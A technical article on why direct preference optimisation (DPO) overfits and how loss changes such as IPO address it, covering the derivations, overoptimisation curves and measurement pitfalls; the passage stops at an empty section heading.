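# Loss modifications against overfitting in direct preference optimisation: IPO, label smoothing, likelihood terms, reference updating and chi-squared objectives

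## How direct preference optimisation works and where it overfits

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. Each training example is a preference pair, two responses to the same prompt, of which an annotator has marked one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses such pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO fits the language model directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, using a loss much like that of an ordinary classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters.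 *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) reports that large projects such as Llama 3 and OLMo soon adopted it.

DPO is simple and takes little compute, but it overfits. If training goes on too long, or if the settings let the model move too far from its starting point, the answers get worse while the loss keeps improving. Several groups have tried to fix this by changing the loss. Whether a given change can work depends on the cause of the overfitting, and there are at least three separate causes.

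### From preference pairs to a loss

The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the model used as the baseline for measuring how far the policy has drifted. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on good example answers but not yet on preferences. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that are improbable under the reference.

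To turn judgements into numbers, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of log 4, about 1.39, gives the higher-reward response an 80% chance, and a 100% chance requires an infinite gap.

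RLHF looks for the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of drift, so that a smaller β allows more of it. DPO starts from the same objective and rearranges it. For any reward function, the best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for a language model. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

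r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy alone. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and define the log-ratio margin

h = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

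The model's probability for the observed label is then σ(βh), and the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(βh) over the training pairs. The implicit reward of a response is β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and βh is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so h is zero for every pair.

The KL penalty no longer appears in the formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says only that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference policy. This is true at the optimum under certain conditions. For example, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the RLHF reward is the exact optimum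 of its own loss. Outside those conditions, the equivalence is less certain. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, and DPO draws none. It evaluates the policy only at the two responses in each pair. In the loss, β only multiplies h, and whether it keeps the policy near the reference depends on the data.

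### Labels that nothing contradicts

The smallest possible dataset is one pair whose label is never contradicted. This "unanimous pair" is the first of two test cases that recur below. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−βh)), and a few values show how it behaves.

| h | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.474 | 0.007 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
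| 100 | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

In every column the loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum. Changing β only stretches or squeezes the curve along the h axis, so no value of β makes the loss rise again and push the policy back towards the reference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry model. If y_w beats y_l with probability 1, the reward gap must be infinite, and putting an infinite gap into the closed form above gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any β. They add that finite data make the problem much more common. If 80% of annotators would prefer y_w, a single label per pair still gives an empirical preference of either 0 or 1. With three labels, all three favour y_w about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which also gives an empirical preference of 1. Fisch and colleagues note that real datasets typically have one annotation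 per example, or a few at most, while the policies have billions of parameters.

They also prove the result for more than one pair. If no response occurs in two pairs, and each response has its own free parameter, then h goes to infinity on every pair at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any β above zero. On their reading, β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but cannot change the solution itself. The speed matters in practice, because at β = 0.5 and h = 50 the slope of the loss is so small that training has effectively stopped. This is one reason why real runs with different β end at different distances from the reference.

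Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF overfits less than DPO on the same data, even though it trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, because reward models underfit in practice. Regularisation keeps their rewards finite even where the labels are unanimous, and with finite rewards the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. This explanation was offered after the fact, without a dedicated experiment, but it fits the algebra.

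β does set a finite destination when labels conflict. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, a method for learning behaviour from comparisons without reinforcement learning, has a loss of the same logistic form but without the reference policy, and the 2023 paper works out its minimum for a pair on which annotators disagree. Carried over to DPO, with c₁ labels for one response and c₂ for the other, the loss is lowest at

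h = (1/β) · log(c₁ / c₂).

If four labels favour one response and one favours the other, h ≈ 13.9 at β = 0.1. Halving β doubles h. As c₂ goes to zero, h goes to infinity, as it does for a pair with unanimous labels.

### Labels that are wrong

Annotators make mistakes, and they disagree. In the example with an 80% preference, one label in five favours the response that most people like less. The DPO loss fits every label as if it were correct.

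The gradient of the loss makes matters worse when labels are wrong. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to σ(−βh). This weight is close to 1 where the implicit reward strongly disagrees with the label, and close to 0 where it strongly agrees. Rafailov and colleagues regard the weighting as essential, because a simpler version of the method without it could cause the language model to degenerate. The weighting concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly when the labels are correct, but it also gives a large weight to a mislabelled pair that the model has learned from other data to rank correctly. If βh = −3 relative to the incorrect label, that pair gets a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the 0.05 given to a correctly labelled pair at βh = 3.

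If a pair is mislabelled and no second annotator contradicts the label, it acts as a unanimous pair with its responses swapped, and h grows without limit in the wrong direction. Mislabelling is a separate problem from the unbounded margin, because a loss that stopped h at a finite value would limit how far the policy moves towards the worse answer but would not stop it from moving that way. To do better, a method needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong, or another source of information about the pair.

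### Probability that moves outside the data

The first two faults concern how the loss treats the responses in a training pair, while the third concerns off-data responses, which appear in no training pair. For a language model, nearly every possible string of text is an off-data response.

The second test case, the unseen third response, has three responses to one prompt and two labels, "y₁ beats y₂" and "y₂ beats y₁". The third response, y₃, appears in no pair. The reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. The total loss is −log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh). Unlike the loss for the unanimous pair, it has a minimum at a finite margin, h = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, about 1.39. But h = 0 only requires y₁ and y₂ to have equal probability, whatever their total. If we write a policy as its probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃, then (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches the minimum, and so does (0, 0, 1), which never produces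 either of the compared responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives both solutions. Strictly, (0, 0, 1) is a limit, because h contains the logarithm of zero there. The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), from the appendix of *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also reaches the minimum and has no zero probabilities.

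The DPO loss is identical for these two policies, but a KL penalty would distinguish them. Suppose that y₃ has a probability of one in a million under the reference. The policy (0, 0, 1) then has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, about 13.8, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a divergence close to zero. If the reference gives y₃ zero probability, the divergence of (0, 0, 1) is infinite. Song and colleagues prove more generally that when the data do not cover every response a policy might produce, DPO can return a policy with infinite KL divergence from its reference. RLHF can avoid this because it computes the penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which would soon include y₃.

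Rafailov and colleagues explain the case with linear algebra adapted from *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They treat the policy as a long vector v with one entry, log π − log π_ref, for each possible combination of prompt and response. Each preference pair becomes a row with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else, so the row times v equals h. Stacking the rows gives a matrix Q, and the loss depends on the policy only through Qv. Adding to v any vector in the null space of Q, meaning any vector that Q sends to zero, therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Q has one row per pair and one column per possible combination of prompt and response, so it has far more columns than rows and its null space is very large.

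When the third response is unseen, Q has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Its null space contains (1, 1, 0), which moves y₁ and y₂ together, and (0, 0, 1), which moves y₃ alone. Suppose each response starts with probability one third. Subtracting 1.20 from the log-probabilities of y₁ and y₂ lowers both probabilities to 0.1, so the three probabilities sum to about 0.53. Adding 0.88 to the log-probability of y₃ raises its probability to 0.8 and brings the sum back to 1. Both changes lie in the null space, so the loss does not change.

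Rafailov and colleagues state this for any dataset that meets two conditions. Every prompt must have at least one off-data response, which is practically always true, and the null space must contain some direction that moves only responses in the data. They describe the second condition as harder and offer contradictory labels as a way to meet it. But a single uncontradicted pair already meets it, because lowering both of its responses by the same amount leaves h unchanged. The contradiction instead gives the loss a minimum at finite h, and so provides an ordinary policy from which to start the construction. Where there is no contradiction, the result of Fisch and colleagues applies. On their disjoint pairs, a policy minimises the loss as soon as the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore be on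 text that never occurs in the training set. This is also why the probability of chosen responses can fall during training, which an added likelihood term is meant to counteract.

The null-space argument applies to any loss that is a function of βh, not only to DPO's logistic loss. Changing the function can change the values of h that training reaches, but two policies with the same h on every pair will still have the same loss.

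### Does training go there?

A proof that bad minima exist does not show that training reaches them. In the example with an unseen third response, the reference policy has h = 0, so it is already a minimum, and training on both labels together would leave it unchanged. If each response had its own free parameter (a logit, the unnormalised log-probability), gradient descent on a unanimous pair would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged. The chosen response would end up with all the probability. Language models instead share weights across responses, so every update also changes the probability of text outside the pair, in directions that the loss does not constrain.

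Some of that movement is desirable. Song and colleagues show that when both responses in a pair are mediocre, a model that generalises well can lower the probability of both and shift it to a better response that is not in the data. But the loss does not distinguish between good and bad responses outside the data.

To see what a network does in practice, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy tree problem small enough for them to track the probability of every possible output. The policy picks one of three actions three times in a row, like a language model writing a three-word answer from a three-word vocabulary, so there are 27 possible paths. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They first trained it to imitate three demonstrated paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those paths, using one of three losses: DPO, IPO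 (a squared loss that aims at a fixed margin), or SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration, whose hinge loss is zero once βh exceeds 1). They repeated this with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference pair, often concentrating it on a few of them, and the two paths in the pair could become much less likely. The trend was similar at all three values of β. So neither a finite target for the margin nor a hinge was enough to keep the policy's probability on the paths in the data, as we would expect from the null-space argument.

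This experiment supports only limited conclusions. One preference over 27 paths is an extreme case by design, and the results were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the policy appeared to keep much of its probability on the chosen path. Three further repetitions varied so much that the paper treats the variation as a sign of how loosely the loss constrains the solution. The dataset also contains no contradiction, so it is closer to a unanimous pair with 25 unseen alternatives than to the three-response example the paper presents alongside it. The tree shows that probability moves away from the data under all three losses. But because the paths have no quality of their own, it cannot show how much worse a real model's answers become as a result, which would require measured curves of quality against distance.

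### Which part of the loss each remedy changes

DPO and its five modifications fit one template. For each pair, the loss computes the ratio of policy to reference probability for both responses, applies a link function to each ratio, multiplies the difference between the results by β, and applies an outer function. In DPO, the link function is the logarithm, the outer function is −log σ, the reference stays fixed throughout training, and the loss has no other term.

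IPO and conservative DPO both replace the outer function. IPO uses a squared error around a target margin, and conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with a probability somewhat below 1. Adding a likelihood term to the pairwise loss directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, so the total loss no longer depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. TR-DPO (trust region DPO) keeps the form of the loss but moves the reference towards the current policy during training. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) changes the link function, so a given ratio of policy to reference probability gives a different implicit reward.

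## What it means to flatten an overoptimisation curve

An overoptimisation curve plots the measured quality of a model's responses against the model's distance from its starting point. It typically rises to a peak and then falls. A new loss can raise the peak, move it, slow the fall beyond it, or leave the curve unchanged and make training stop at a different point on it. Any of these can improve a trained model's score, so a better score alone is not enough to tell which happened. A loss flattens the curve if the model loses less quality at matched distances past the peak and the peak is no lower. It shifts the curve if the peak moves, or a different β reaches it, while the relative fall beyond the peak stays the same.

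### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for RLHF. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every point of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a language model to score highly under a proxy and used the gold model to score its responses during training. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

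They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the curves follow

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that differ from curve to curve (originally α and β, but β already has another meaning in DPO). A second formula, R(d) = d(a − bd), fits best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

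Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying candidates on the data rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start of the curve. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated much worse.

### Every curve of this form has the same relative shape

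The slope of R is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero at

d* = exp(a/b − 1),

and substituting d* back into the formula gives a peak height of b·d*. Now measure distance in units of the peak distance, x = d/d*, and divide the gain by its peak value. Both constants cancel:

R(d) / R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

At 1.5 times the peak distance, 89% of the peak gain remains. At twice the distance 61% remains, and at about 2.72 times the distance the model is no better than at the start. These percentages are the same for every a and b, so fitting the formula to a new loss can show that the peak has moved or changed height, but not that the curve has flattened, meaning that it falls more slowly relative to its peak.

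For example, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy reward model in reinforcement learning, while b fell as the proxy grew. If a = 1 and b drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. This is a clear improvement, but in both cases a run that goes to twice its peak distance loses 39% of its peak gain.

Readers can easily mistake a shifted peak for a flatter curve. For example, two losses might both reach a peak gain of 10, one at d = 4 and the other at d = 6.

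| d | KL (d²) | Gain, peak at d = 4 | Gain, peak at d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 36 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 64 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 144 | −3.0 | 6.1 |

At d = 8, the first loss has fallen almost four points from its peak and the second only half a point, so a comparison at that single KL would make the second look far more robust. A comparison at d = 2 would favour the first. At twice their own peak distances, d = 8 for the first and d = 12 for the second, both have a gain of 6.1. Matching the absolute distance past the peak is also misleading. Four units past the peak, the first loss is at 6.1 and the second at 8.2, because four units is a smaller step on a wider curve. "Matched distances" must therefore mean equal multiples of each curve's own d*.

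The second loss is still useful to anyone who must train to a KL of 64. But someone who can measure quality during training and stop at the peak reaches a quality of 10 with either loss, so flattening helps when the peak's location is unknown and training goes past it.

Detecting flattening takes a formula with at least one more constant. Gao and colleagues also tried a power law, d(a − b·d^c), in which c controls the relative shape. As c approaches zero, the curve approaches the logarithmic one, which keeps 61% of its peak gain at twice the peak's distance. The curve keeps 34% with c = 0.5 and nothing with c = 1, which is the best-of-n formula. Negative values of c, with the signs of a and b reversed, give curves flatter than the logarithmic one. Their best fits had small values of c, so they dropped the extra constant, but it is the constant of interest for a study of loss modifications.

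### The measured curves for DPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues, whose toy tree problem showed probability moving outside the data, also measured these curves on language models. They trained Pythia models, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 preference pairs. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the task, then trained it for one epoch, a single pass through the pairs, with each combination of three objectives (DPO, SLiC and IPO) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. They also evaluated four evenly spaced checkpoints within the epoch.

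Quality here means a win rate, which replaces the gold score in the formula. For each of 256 held-out prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the one in the dataset. The two summaries appeared in random order to cancel GPT-4's position bias.

DPO and SLiC gave similar curves, with the win rate rising with KL and then falling at all three model sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate started to fall almost at once, and the model reached a higher KL than the larger models at the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. IPO runs reached lower KLs, and their win rates fell less. Gemma2-2b showed a similar trend when trained with DPO and SLiC on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, as did the Pythia results when plotted against the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

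Runs with a wide KL budget (small β) did best after only 25% of the data, and their win rate fell for the rest of the epoch as KL kept rising. With 128 pairs per batch, 25% of the data is about 180 steps. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these runs peaked about 30 steps after it reached its full value. Stopping after one epoch, a common precaution against overfitting, did not prevent their decline.

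For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses had little or no correlation with the win rate, and the training loss predicted it no better. Finding the peak therefore requires a separate measurement of response quality.

Gao's formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The quadratic in d is symmetric about its peak, so at twice the peak distance it has returned to its starting value, while Gao's logarithmic curve still has 61% of its peak gain. The data strongly support a rise and a fall, but because such different curves fit about equally well, they give much weaker evidence about how steeply quality falls at large distances, which is the part of the curve that a flatter loss would change.

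A relative fall is also harder to define for win rates. The gold score is zero at the start by definition, whereas the fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before preference training. If the win rate starts at 30%, peaks at 50% and drops to 42%, the model has lost 40% of what preference training added but only 16% of its peak win rate. The 40% is the figure to compare with x(1 − log x).

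In the same study, one loss change altered the curve without removing the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for response length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, because DPO tends to produce increasingly long answers. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL. The corrected model did better than standard DPO when the comparison allowed for length, but worse at low KL. The correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

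### How small a difference the data can show

A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 256), or about 3 points. A fall is the difference between two win rates, so its standard error is about 4.4 points if the errors are independent. Comparing the falls under two losses involves four win rates, which raises the standard error to 6.3 points. The win rate under one loss would have to fall about 12 points further than under the other for the difference to reach two standard errors. Reducing the standard error of this comparison to 2 points would take about 2,500 prompts. If the same prompts are used throughout, the errors partly cancel, and how much depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same prompts.

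Choosing the best checkpoint biases its score upward. If five checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would still average about 3.6 points above their true level, and the other scores would look like a decline.

Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once because of the cost, and reported no error bars. The prompt-sampling error does not include variation between repeated training runs, which was large in their tree experiment. The hump is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears across losses, model sizes and values of β. But a difference of a few points between two runs could be.

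### Why β, training steps and KL give different answers

A plot of quality against β helps a practitioner choose a setting and shows how much a poor choice lowers quality. Plotting quality against training steps shows when to stop. Plotting it against KL shows how good the responses are for a given amount of drift, however long the drift took. The same loss can look better on one of these plots and unchanged on another.

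The KL penalty in RLHF is an example. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as early stopping would. The penalised run therefore seems protected from the late decline when the gold score is plotted against training steps, but not when it is plotted against KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but a DPO variant that only slowed the drift would produce the same two plots.

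For DPO, β is a poor substitute for distance. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio margin h is −βσ(−βh), so β also multiplies the size of each update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out the consequence by assuming that training effectively stops once the size of this slope falls below some threshold τ. The margin then ends at

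h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β grows further. Lowering β therefore allows more drift only down to a point. Lowering it further prevents drift by making the updates too small.

Kruzhilov's experiments match this pattern. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and averaged over five seeds, ended at a KL of 0.83 per token with β = 0.002, but only 0.54 with β = 0.01. With β = 0.0005 it stayed close to the reference. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, partly hide this effect, but it reappears when β is very small. Rafailov and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser and found that the final KL depended clearly on β, so their β sweep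 still covers a range of distances. But the mapping from β to distance holds only for a given loss, optimiser and learning rate, so giving two losses the same β does not make them comparable.

The loss value does not help either, because it depends only on the product βh. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence differed several-fold.

KL is the best of the three axes for this question, but it has limits too. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy add KL without making its responses better or worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Dividing the distances on each curve by the distance at which it peaks reduces the problem. If two losses differ only in that one needs 1.5 times the distance for every gain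 or decline in quality, as in the table above, this rescaling removes the difference.

### The number of comparisons also moves the peak

More preference data should let a policy move further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give this idea a formula. Their model treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy chooses a response using M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget K. Its expected gain is then at most

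s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because the best of m normal draws lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. When K is small, the budget limits the gain, and when K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data do. The best budget should therefore grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth.

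To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach, then did the same for a method that reweights sampled responses by their proxy reward. With the smallest proxy, best-of-n sampling and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. This is strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. √log M had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies.

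These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on where to place the KL budget comes from the theory. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, so applying the result to DPO is an extrapolation. If it carries over, cutting the 92,000 TL;DR pairs to 9,200 would reduce log M from 11.4 to 9.1 and, ignoring p, lower the best d by about a tenth. That change is modest, but if two losses were trained on datasets of different sizes, it would look like an effect of the new loss.

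### Four measurements

Separating flattening from shifting takes four measurements, made with the same data, starting model and judge.

| Measurement | If the curve flattens | If the curve only shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the peak, d* | May move or stay | Moves, unless only the β that reaches it changes |
| Height of the peak above the starting model | Same or higher | May change |
| Share of the peak gain left at equal multiples of d* | Larger | Same |
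| Loss of quality when β or the number of epochs changes | Smaller, if the distances reached are the same | Can go either way |

The height of the peak matters because if a loss barely lets the policy improve, there is little gain to lose. A curve that peaks at a gain of 6 and falls to 5 at twice the peak distance keeps 83% of its peak gain. A curve that peaks at 10 and falls to 6.1 at twice the peak distance keeps only 61%, but its gain is still higher than the first curve's peak.

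Practitioners first notice how sensitive a loss is to β and the number of epochs, but this sensitivity can fall without any change to the curve. Suppose two losses share a curve that peaks at d = 4. If halving β moves the first from d = 4 to d = 8, its gain falls by 39%. If the same change moves the second only to d = 5, its gain falls by 3%. The second loss is easier to tune, which is useful, but a run that reached d = 8 would do just as badly under either.

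The third measurement is decisive and the hardest to obtain. It requires runs well past the peak under both losses, to at least 1.5 or 2 times d*, with enough prompts and seeds to measure the fall. If every run under a new loss ends before or near its peak, we can't tell whether the new loss has a flatter curve or has the same curve and the runs stopped too early to show the decline.

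## IPO: a squared loss with a fixed target margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the log-ratio margin h towards a fixed number. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the unbounded margins they had found in DPO. IPO does bound the margin, but the policy also tends to stop closer to its starting point, so it is hard to tell whether IPO flattens the overoptimisation curve or the policy only moves less far along it.

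### A general objective for preferences

Where RLHF infers a reward from preferences, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write an objective in terms of the preferences themselves. Let p*(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′, and let μ be the policy that produced the responses in the dataset. Their objective, ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), is to choose the policy π that maximises

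E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The coefficient τ plays the part that β plays in RLHF.

If Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

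The log-odds grow without limit as a preference probability approaches 1, which is why DPO's margin is unbounded. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Any bounded Ψ avoids this problem. IPO uses the simplest one, the identity Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The objective is then the probability that the policy's response beats a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. This objective does not need the Bradley-Terry model.

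### From the objective to the loss

The best policy has the same closed form as in RLHF, with a new quantity in place of the reward. This is p*(y ≻ μ), the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. For any two responses the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

h(y, y′) = [p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ.

A squared error between the two sides would fit the policy, but a preference dataset contains single labels rather than p*(y ≻ μ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the bracket with the label, 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise, changes the expected loss only by a constant. The replacement would be wrong for an individual pair, but it works on average because y and y′ come from the same distribution and h is a term for y minus a term for y′.

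Each labelled pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the error is (h − 1/τ)². With the rejected response first, the margin is −h and the label is 0, so the error is h². The average of the two is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, and the IPO loss is therefore the average over the training pairs of

(h − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5.

### The same name covers several targets

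Later papers scale this loss differently. Rafailov and colleagues write it as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β, twice the original value for the same coefficient. *C2-DPO* (2025) derives IPO as a classification loss whose target is βh = 1/2. On that reading, IPO trains the model to give every observed label a probability of σ(1/2), about 62%, or about 73% with the scaling of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO instead pushes the probability towards 100%.

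The multiplier in front of the square also varies. The algorithm that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues print has an extra factor of τ, which makes the gradient smaller without changing the target. In the table, the coefficient (τ or β) is 0.1.

| Loss | Target for h | Size of the slope at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 5 | 10 |
| τ(h − 1/(2τ))² | 5 | 1 |
| (βh − 1/2)² | 5 | 0.1 |
| (βh − 1)² | 10 | 0.2 |
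| DPO, −log σ(βh) | none | 0.05 |

An adaptive optimiser removes most of the difference in slope but not the difference in target, so "IPO at 0.1" may mean a target margin of 5 in one paper and 10 in another.

Response length can cause a much larger discrepancy. The derivation above sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, but some code may average them instead. If both responses have 100 tokens, an averaged margin of 5 is a summed margin of 500, so the same τ allows a hundred times as much movement. Keeping the summed target at 5 would require an averaged target of 0.05, or τ = 10. If the two responses differ in length, no value of τ makes the versions equivalent, because each response's sum is divided by a different number.

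Neither version treats length neutrally. A summed target of 5 allows 0.5 per token on a ten-token answer but only 0.01 per token on a 500-token answer. Averaging evens this out, but it no longer matches the objective, which concerns the distribution that the model samples from. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. From here on, h is the sum.

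### How the margin responds to disagreement

Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, and let h be the margin in favour of y₁. The expected IPO loss is

p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

h = (2p − 1) / (2τ).

The corresponding margin for DPO is (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

| Share preferring y₁ | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.0216 |
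|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 3 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46.0 | 22.6 |
| 100% | 5 | infinite | 23.1 |

Comparing the two middle columns exaggerates the difference between the losses, because much of it comes from the choice of coefficients. In the last column, τ is small enough that IPO gives the same margin as DPO at 80%. The two losses then give similar margins for contested pairs and diverge only as the labels approach unanimity. The near-unanimous part of the table matters most in practice, because every pair in a dataset with one label per pair looks unanimous.

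Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same IPO formula for a dataset in which a fraction of labels are flipped, and work out how the margin changes during training. For an isolated pair under continuous gradient descent, IPO's margin converges exponentially to its target, while DPO's margin has no target and keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time.

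Their measurements on language models mostly agree with the theory. In the main run, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a margin of 1,540 after 2,000 steps of DPO with β = 0.1, while under IPO with τ = 0.1 the margin oscillated around its target of 5. On six further models, DPO ended between 204 and 629, and IPO stayed near 5. IPO missed the target on three other datasets, where it ended near 0, at 1.1 and at 8.5. DPO's margins are also larger than the theory of an isolated pair can explain. At βh = 154 the pair's own gradient is almost zero, so updates on other pairs, or the optimiser's rescaling of tiny gradients, must account for much of the growth.

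### The two test cases

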